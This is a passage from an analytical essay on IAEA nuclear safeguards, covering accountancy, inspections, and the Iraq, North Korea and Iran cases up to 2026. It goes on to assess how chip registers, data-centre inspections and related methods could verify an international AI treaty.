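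Neither set of figures leaves a wide margin of safety. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled designer needs less than 8 kg. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in about seven to ten days. A state that had prepared everything else could therefore finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice that the metal was gone. The goals are a compromise between how fast a state might move and how often the agency can send inspectors.

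### Declarations and material accountancy

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches the design, since an undeclared pipe or back room could be used to remove material. The state must also run a national accounting system, which collects records from the operators and sends regular reports to the agency. States with hardly any nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of these procedures.

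The IAEA then divides each plant into one or more material balance areas and treats each of them rather like a bank account. At the end of a period, often a year, the operator measures everything that is there and compares it with what the books predict:

**Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships out 950 kg and finds 446 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 400 + 1,000 − 950 − 446, or 4 kg.

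A result of 4 kg may reflect measurement error rather than theft, because scales and chemical tests are never perfect. The figure can just as easily come out negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. If the operator's measurements are good to about half a per cent, an error of 5 kg on 1,000 kg of receipts would be unremarkable. Inspectors worry when the figure is too large for measurement error to explain, or when small losses keep adding up.

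Some nuclear material also gets stuck in pipes, filters and other equipment, which the IAEA calls hold-up. Operators mostly estimate it from models, with larger errors than ordinary measurements, and they may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant. In 1994 a Japanese plutonium fuel plant at Tokai had about 70 kg of plutonium stuck in its equipment, nearly nine significant quantities. The plutonium was still in the plant, but inspectors could not be sure of that until the operator cleaned it out and measured it.

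A dishonest state could also keep its accounts balanced by lying, for example by removing plutonium from a container and still reporting the container as full. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample themselves and compare the results with the operator's. If a store holds 100 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium each, the state could get one significant quantity by emptying four of them. An inspector who tests 20 canisters at random has about a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one empty canister, and one who tests 50 has about a 94 per cent chance. If the state instead took a little from every canister, the inspector would need fewer tests but more precise instruments. The IAEA uses calculations like these to plan inspections that make cheating risky without checking everything.

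### The limit at a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year

Accountancy works best where the material comes in large, countable pieces. Most reactors use sealed fuel assemblies with individual identification numbers, so an inspector can count them and check that nobody has swapped or opened them. Accountancy is harder at what the IAEA calls bulk handling facilities, where uranium or plutonium passes through as powder, liquid or gas, and it is hardest at the largest reprocessing plants.

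Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in accounting for that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could in principle remove enough plutonium for several bombs without making the discrepancy in the accounts any larger than in an ordinary year.

Inspectors who relied on one balance a year could reliably detect only very large diversions. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They can then raise the alarm only when the unaccounted material exceeds about 132 kg. If the state takes 8 kg, or one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 6. The state would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the chance to reach 95 per cent.

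More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1 per cent error is less than 7 kg. If the state takes 8 kg in a single month, the chance of an alarm is about one in three. But the state can spread the theft over the year and take less than 1 kg a month. Twelve balances a year also make false alarms more likely. If each balance has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. And if the plant's instruments always err in the same direction, the monthly errors add up.

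The IAEA does not rely on accountancy alone at large reprocessing plants. It also installs its own instruments to follow material through the process and keeps inspectors there much of the time. This costs a lot, but few states without nuclear weapons have such a plant. Accountancy might have failed as the basis of a worldwide system if every country with a reactor had also built one.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

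Inspectors cannot stay with every container all year, so after measuring one they often close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. A determined person could cut through the seal in seconds, but would leave a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. Otherwise, they must measure again and ask why the seal was broken.

Cameras do the same job for larger spaces, such as the pool where a reactor keeps its spent fuel. They take pictures at set intervals or when something moves, and inspectors check the pictures for events the operator did not report, such as the arrival of a transport container. The IAEA puts the cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Some cameras and radiation sensors send their data directly to the agency, so inspectors need to visit less often. If a camera fails or loses power, the record has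 a gap, and inspectors may have to count everything again.

Inspectors first visit to check the state's initial declaration. In later routine inspections, they compare the plant's records with its reports, test samples of the material, and service the seals and cameras. The IAEA announces many of these visits in advance but makes some with little or no notice. During a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to agreed points in the plant where material passes or collects. If the IAEA thinks it has too little information, it can request a special inspection, possibly at a place the state has not declared. It has hardly ever requested one, and it cannot force entry if the state refuses.

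The agency has limited means. Di Sario puts its total staff at about 2,500, many of whom work in other areas, such as medicine and agriculture, and reports that its budget has been falling in real terms. The director general's chief of staff complained to reporters that member states now expect inspectors to fly ten hours in economy class and then go straight to a nuclear plant.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

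For its first three decades, the IAEA mainly checked what states declared. Its inspectors could show quite reliably that declared uranium was still where it should be, but they had little chance of finding a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, the agency gave much more attention to undeclared activity.

Environmental sampling was one of the new tools. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a particle to work out how enriched the uranium is. If an operator has declared that its plant never enriches uranium above 5 per cent and a particle is 40 per cent uranium-235, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Nuclear plants shed such particles constantly, and removing them all is very difficult,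 so a sample can reveal work that ended years earlier.

Inspectors cannot always tell from a particle where the nuclear work that produced it took place, because the particle might have arrived on second-hand equipment from another country or on somebody's clothes. Sampling therefore gives them a useful question to investigate more often than a final answer. They also need access to roughly the right building before they can take a sample.

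The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened that access. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing, its factories for items such as centrifuges, and its plans for the coming years. It must also report exports of specialised goods, such as reactor-grade graphite when more than 30 tonnes go to one country within 12 months. With this information, the agency can check whether the parts of a nuclear programme are consistent with each other. A country that mines far more uranium than its reactors could use, or makes centrifuges but declares no plant that would use them, attracts the agency's attention even if its nuclear material accounts balance.

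Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They may look around and take samples, but they cannot search the whole country at will. The state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still carry out the checks they came to make.

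Analysts in Vienna combine the results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. They compare this information with a model of every technical process that leads from uranium ore to bomb material, to assess which routes a particular state could take. This state-level approach, which Bytchkov and Carlson describe, depends more on judgement than counting canisters does. Some governments have worried that such judgements could become political.

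The protocol allows the IAEA to reach a broader conclusion about a country's nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace gives figures from the early 2020s, when the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. Another 60 countries had the protocol, but the agency had not finished looking for undeclared activity there. For those, and for 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

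Accepting the protocol is voluntary, and the states that worry inspectors most have the least reason to accept it. Thomas and White count 191 states with safeguards agreements in 2025, but only 143 with the protocol in force. Many of the states without it have no significant nuclear industry, which makes the gap less alarming, but in some states inspectors still have only their older, weaker powers.

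If the inspectors find a serious problem and the state cannot explain it, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can declare that the state has broken its agreement, cut off the agency's help and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block them with the veto that Baruch wanted to take away.

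## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: when safeguards were broken

Iraq, North Korea and Iran have been the most serious cases to reach the IAEA's Board and the Security Council. All three joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons and promised to declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme for about ten years, caught North Korea in a false declaration within months, and have been investigating Iran since 2003.

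### Iraq

Iraq's safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors usually came twice a year to count it and never found any missing.

After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraqi scientists secretly began learning to enrich uranium. They did much of the early work in buildings on the same site that inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Later they built larger plants elsewhere. Their main method used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few export officials were watching for the parts.

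After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and again found it all in place. Bombing in the Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. The inspectors would probably have noticed missing fuel on their next visit, but by then Iraq might have had the uranium it needed.

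After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. That June, an IAEA team photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September, Iraqi guards kept another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents about bomb design. Over the next few years, the IAEA destroyed the secret plants and had the highly enriched uranium removed from the country.

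Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had followed their rules and still missed a large weapons programme. That failure led to the Additional Protocol. Enforcement after the war was unusually strong, but only because an American-led army had just defeated Iraq, and few treaties can rely on a military victory to enforce them.

Iraq also shows that a powerful government can ignore inspectors who are right. In March 2003, after more than three months of new inspections, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search afterwards found no such programme.

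### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990.

The IAEA could check when North Korea had separated its plutonium because one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Separating plutonium from spent fuel also removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. Samples from the plant at Yongbyon gave several different dates, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

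American satellite pictures also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions because China opposed them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The following year North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

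The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but made a deal instead. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, claiming that only one day of its old notice period remained.

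The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal, and adopted broad ones only after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Those sanctions have since weakened, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

Inspectors raised concerns 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. In that time, other governments secured a useful eight-year freeze on plutonium production, but they never agreed on a penalty severe enough to dissuade North Korea.

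### Iran and the agreement of 2015

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building the plant was arguably legal, because the rules Iran then followed required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors also found that Iran had concealed uranium imports and years of experiments. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts how the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it did not, passed several rounds of sanctions. Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

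The sanctions helped produce an agreement in 2015 between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China). The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. That stockpile would contain at most 11 kg of uranium-235, about a seventh of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Iran also accepted wider inspections, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions.

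The negotiators found an ingenious way around the veto, which the press called "snapback". Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out how it worked:

1. Any party to the agreement could tell the Council that another party was seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the old sanctions suspended.
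3. If it did not adopt one, the sanctions returned automatically.

A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning.

The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. From 2019 Iran went over one limit after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and soon afterwards began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

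Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blames the American withdrawal for the loss of trust. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, replies that Iran then built up a stock far beyond any plausible civilian need. Both claims are right but incomplete. The agreement collapsed although its verification worked, because its strongest party no longer wanted it. But the withdrawal did not oblige Iran to enrich uranium to a level that no other state without nuclear weapons has reached.

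Criticism without a penalty did not help. After the Board passed a resolution against Iran in November 2024, Iran retaliated by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60 per cent uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

### From the strikes of June 2025 to the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding was mostly about secret work done years earlier. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and concluded that three of these had been part of an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran gave no credible explanation.

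The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes most of what happened over the following year. The table adds later events from press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites; the United States joins in on 22 June; the IAEA stops its inspections |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
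| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| Late September 2025 | UN sanctions return through snapback |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran and hit nuclear sites again |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
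| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it still cannot rule out diversion |

The heaviest fighting died down in April 2026, but the war has not formally ended. Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026) reports that on 1 December the speaker of Iran's parliament called the situation "neither war nor peace", with an American naval blockade still in force.

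Inspectors visited some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the Bushehr power station, the Tehran research reactor and three other places in the capital. Since February 2026 they have seen only Bushehr. Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the IAEA doesn't know its exact location.

### What 440.9 kg amounts to

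The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,040.5 kg of enriched uranium in gas form when Israel attacked. The table converts this into significant quantities, assuming that each batch was at the top of its enrichment range.

| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 to 1.5 |
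| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Governments worry most about the uranium in the last row, 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is 10.6 times the IAEA's figure of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has spoken of as many as ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one. The 20 per cent row has a range because the IAEA's figure changes from 75 kg to 25 kg at that enrichment.

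Iran would probably still want to enrich the uranium further, to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is already done. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238, which a bomb does not need, for each kilogram of uranium-235. Enrichment to 60 per cent leaves about 0.7 kg of that uranium-238, and enrichment to 90 per cent leaves about 0.1 kg. Iran would then have to turn the enriched uranium from gas into metal and build a working weapon around it, which takes other skills and more time.

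Much of this uranium probably survived the bombing. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Iran had stored a large part of it in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to be intact. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images. It asked to enter the tunnels, but Iran refused.

### Continuity of knowledge

After the IAEA measures nuclear material, it uses seals, cameras and repeat visits to keep an unbroken record, which it calls "continuity of knowledge". The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but by December 2026 it had not seen Iran's for nearly 18 months.

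Letting the inspectors back in would not fully restore the record of Iran's uranium. Suppose they found 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran could plausibly say that bombs had destroyed or buried the other 40.9 kg. But that amount contains about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Inspectors might have to dig through contaminated rubble to find out whether it was there.

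Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg of uranium, they could not rule out that Iran had enriched some of its other uranium at a secret plant in the meantime. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot say how many machines exist or where they are.

Diplomats need this information too. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) observes that, without inspectors, each government has to rely on its own intelligence estimates, and negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

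According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the November report concludes that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material from peaceful use, but does not find that it has. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, stressed this difference in his *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), telling the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram". That may well be true, but a state that has agreed to inspections of its uranium also breaks its agreement by blocking them.

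### Did inspections give cover for attack?

Iran says that it cannot let inspectors in because the inspections helped its enemies. It makes two rather different accusations.

Iran's mission in Vienna claimed in November that information gathered by inspectors could help to guide strikes. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic report, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. An American offer of $20 million for information about the nuclear programme has added to the suspicion that inspections could serve foreign intelligence.

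This fear has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN commission that was looking for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. In Iran's case, the attackers hardly needed inspectors to find Natanz and Fordow, whose locations had been public for years. An accurate report of where the uranium is now would be more useful to them, and the safeguards agreement requires Iran to give the IAEA one.

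The other accusation is that the Board's findings served as a political excuse for attacking Iran. In a letter quoted in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Araghchi pointed out that less than 24 hours passed between the Board's resolution of June 2025 and Israel's first attack. He is right about the timing, but Israel could not have planned such a campaign in a day. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public. But the Board could hardly have kept quiet about a breach just because somebody might use it as a pretext.

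Najafi also cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, specifically its rules on obligations that become impossible to perform and on fundamental changes of circumstances. This argument is fairly persuasive for a bombed plant during an air campaign. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 did not affect, and it is hard to reconcile with the law by which Iran itself suspended cooperation. Grossi says that Iran's conditions for letting inspectors return have also changed. In Cairo the two sides discussed safety and contamination, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement first.

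Still, other governments will have noticed what happened to Iran. It had inspectors at its plants almost every day until June 2025, yet two nuclear-armed states bombed it. North Korea threw its inspectors out, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked. In November Iranian MPs debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Grossi said leaving would be a sovereign decision but an unwise one.

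### The referral of September 2026

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but sets no deadline. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the Board put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany described the delay as patience, meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

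The IAEA Board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described new sanctions as unlikely, since Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility".

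Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked Iran for immediate access at the Council's October meeting. Iran did not grant it. At the Board's November meeting, Russia and China joined Iran in stating that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

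The Board had taken the same step against Iran 20 years earlier, in 2006, and sanctions followed within the year. The IAEA had less to worry about then, because Iran had no stock of highly enriched uranium. The main change since then has been in relations between the great powers.

Snapback got around the veto in 2025, but Russia and China deny that the restored sanctions are valid. Iran sells most of its oil to China, so the sanctions are much weaker if China ignores them. Iran also responded to the sanctions by halting the Cairo agreement, so the penalty for blocking inspectors made inspections less likely, at least in the short run.

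### The successes

Iraq, North Korea and Iran give a bleak picture of safeguards because they are the cases where safeguards failed. South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government helps them. It joined the NPT in 1991, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that it had built six bombs and taken them apart before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA then had to establish that South Africa had not kept a seventh bomb or the uranium for one.

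Inspectors went through years of operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant, worked out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with what the country had declared. They interviewed people who had worked on the bombs and watched as the shafts dug for a nuclear test were made unusable. They concluded that the figures were consistent and found no sign that anything was missing. The IAEA was not responsible for the decision to disarm, which the government had already made, but its inspections gave South Africa's neighbours a much better reason to believe de Klerk's account than his word alone.

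The wider record also looks good at first sight, because nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer states than Kennedy feared. Of the roughly 185 states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since tested one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

That comparison exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because states chose whether to join. A government that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, while one that didn't gave up little by signing. Many of the countries most able to build nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, were also under American protection, which they would have risked losing if they had tried. There is no way to know how many of them would have gone ahead without inspectors.

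The effect of safeguards may not be separable from that of alliances and sanctions. Other countries need to know what a government is doing before they can put pressure on it, and inspections achieve little unless somebody acts on the findings. After South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure to end their nuclear weapons programmes, both could use inspections to show that they had stopped. Safeguards probably had the most effect on states that were undecided about building a bomb, or that were willing to go without one as long as their neighbours did.

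### Detection and response

The nuclear record supports doubts about enforcing an AI treaty much more strongly than doubts about verifying compliance with it. Critics often raise the two objections together.

Inspectors have been better at checking what a state declares, and at following up a lead, than at finding a secret site without one. They missed Iraq's programme before 1991, and an opposition group drew attention to Iran's site at Natanz. Israeli intelligence, not the IAEA, discovered the reactor that Syria was building in secret, which Israel bombed in 2007. But inspectors used traces of plutonium to show that North Korea's declaration was false, found uranium at sites that Iran said had no nuclear role, and were right about Iraq in 2003 when several intelligence services were wrong.

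The response to each violation depended on powerful states. Iraq disarmed after it lost a war to an American-led coalition. Iran accepted strict limits when all five permanent members of the Security Council wanted them, and dropped them after the United States left the agreement. The Council could not agree on penalties for North Korea until it was too late. When the Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, Russia and China opposed the move, and the Council did nothing.

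Military force is no substitute for that agreement. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 damaged Iran's enrichment plants and may have delayed a bomb, if Iran was going to build one. They also ended the inspections through which everyone, including the attackers, had known where the uranium was.

An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would be weaker still, because the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself. Detecting breaches would help even so, because either country could respond to the other's breach by dropping the limits too, without the Council's approval. But it would have to learn of the breach in time. Nuclear inspectors gave other governments years of warning about North Korea, whereas an AI developer that broke a limit on training might gain from it within months.

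## Applying nuclear inspection methods to AI

Critics of an AI treaty doubt that inspectors could find a breach at all, let alone in time for other states to respond. A trained model is a file of numbers, so it gives off no radiation and leaves no particles for inspectors to collect with a cloth. But inspectors could look for the chips that produced the file, the electricity those chips used or the people who ran them. The IAEA already has methods for some of this work.

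### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a state's nuclear programme. For each tool, she looks for one counterpart that could check how developers build models and another that could check their computing power. She then assesses how hard the technology would be, whether one country could introduce it alone, who would want to, and whether it could be running within a year.

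| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish more about their computing use, audits and incidents | Medium | It depends on the developers' goodwill |
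| Physical inventory list | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | No central body has the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their own countries. A version for AI would be cheap and might well catch a careless developer. But it could include only published or leaked information, so it would probably miss a model that a developer trained in secret and used only for its own research.

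These ratings mostly reflect how easily somebody could start using a tool, rather than how much the tool would prove. The inventory list has the lowest rating of the three, even though material accountancy is based on lists like it. Krawec rates it low because nobody can compel companies to hand over such a list, but a treaty could create a body with that power. Her rating is therefore a good reason to doubt that inspections could start soon, but it does little to show that inspectors could never verify a treaty.

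The IAEA's instruments for measuring radiation and the composition of nuclear material carry over worst. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and suggests some substitutes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how rival states could check each other's data centres. Their findings suggest this comparison:

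| IAEA method | Closest AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Running balance of nuclear material | Register of advanced chips, from factory to scrapyard | Fairly well; it needs engineering but no new science |
| Inspectors' visits | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Well for counting chips, badly for seeing what they compute |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras and tamper-evident cases around servers | Well; data centres already use cameras |
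| Checks on a plant's design | Checks for hidden rooms while a data centre is under construction | Well |
| Swabs for uranium particles | Power meters and infrared images of waste heat | Partly; they reveal heavy computing but not its purpose |
| Measuring enrichment | Tests of what a model can do | Badly |

### Chips as the counterpart to nuclear material

AI development needs chips, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and often water. Baker and colleagues compare these and conclude that chips are the best thing to count. Data and algorithms take up hardly any space, and electricity and water have too many other uses. Advanced AI chips are fairly specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, housed in large buildings. Hatz finds several proposals that would control the supply of chips much as the nuclear regime controls the supply of uranium and plutonium.

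Chips are also expensive and come from few suppliers. An Nvidia H100 has sold for about $30,000. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories made more advanced chips in 2023, and that Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel dominated production. Because production is concentrated, inspectors could start by counting chips at these factories, though China is working hard to reduce its dependence on foreign ones.

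Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor. An inspector does not have to weigh powder or estimate how much has stuck in the pipes. But the number of chips makes them hard to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If a register traced 99 per cent of those, about 40,000 would still be missing, enough to train a very large model.

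Missing chips would matter much less if they were spread among thousands of small owners. Training a frontier model quickly would normally require bringing them together and powering them. At about 700 watts each, 40,000 H100s would draw 28 megawatts before cooling, and infrared satellite images might show the waste heat. A chip could also help prove its location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

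However, a chip can do forbidden work without being moved. Plutonium is harmless while it stays in a sealed canister, but a chip in a declared data centre could forecast the weather one day and train a banned model the next, and it would look the same on both days. Uranium also has peaceful uses, but an inspector can get a good idea of what it is for by measuring how enriched it is.

Software can partly fill this gap by recognising AI training from the way a data centre uses power and moves data. Ansari cites a test in which such software was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of training jobs and 5 per cent of other jobs. It will correctly flag nine or ten training runs, but also wrongly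 flag about 50 other jobs. The test also didn't include attempts to mislead the software.

The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly once training is over. If a state gives another state 8 kg of plutonium, it has 8 kg less, and both states' accounts should show the change. A developer that gives away a copy of its model's weights still has the original. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make a theft somewhat easier to notice. Inspectors could use chips to monitor a large model's training and large-scale use, but not to determine who has a copy.

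### The four checks

IAEA inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct and that it is complete. Baker and colleagues take this pair of tests as their starting point and arrive at four claims that an AI inspector might have to check:

1. The developer really did the computing that it declared.
2. The models, data and code in the declared work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
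4. There are no undeclared data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that somebody could use for a violation.

An inspection system is roughly as good as its weakest check. For example, perfect power meters in every known data centre would be of little use if nobody was looking for unknown ones.

Whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty depends a great deal on its terms, because some agreements would need only one of the four checks. If states agreed to limit how many chips each of them owned, inspectors would need only the fourth. If a developer promised to serve customers with a particular model and not a cheaper one, inspectors would need only the first. A ban on training or widely using models with certain dangerous abilities would need all four.

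Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A much lower threshold would soon cover ordinary consumers, since 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s.

### Six layers of verification

The paper proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle perform all four checks. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. It roughly orders the layers by how long they would take to build, but gives no estimates in years. Methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. External devices need more research, though engineers could fit some of them to existing chips. Reliable security features inside the chips would probably take longest, because they might require new chips.

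| Layer | What it would detect | What existed in 2025 | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Differences between the declared work and the chip's own record | Commercial versions with doubtful security | Safer designs, and perhaps millions of new chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Proposals and early research | Devices that both sides trust, and a way to analyse the data |
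| Power and other sensors | Chips that run for longer, or use more power, than the declared work requires | Ordinary meters, but no complete method | Better estimates of how much computing the readings imply |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that employees know about | Programmes in other industries | Protection, rewards and a safe way to reach inspectors |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between what employees say and what the state declared | Interviews in other kinds of inspection | Agreed limits on the questions |
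| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, false declarations and other secret breaches | Intelligence agencies | Little new technology, but other states may distrust the findings |

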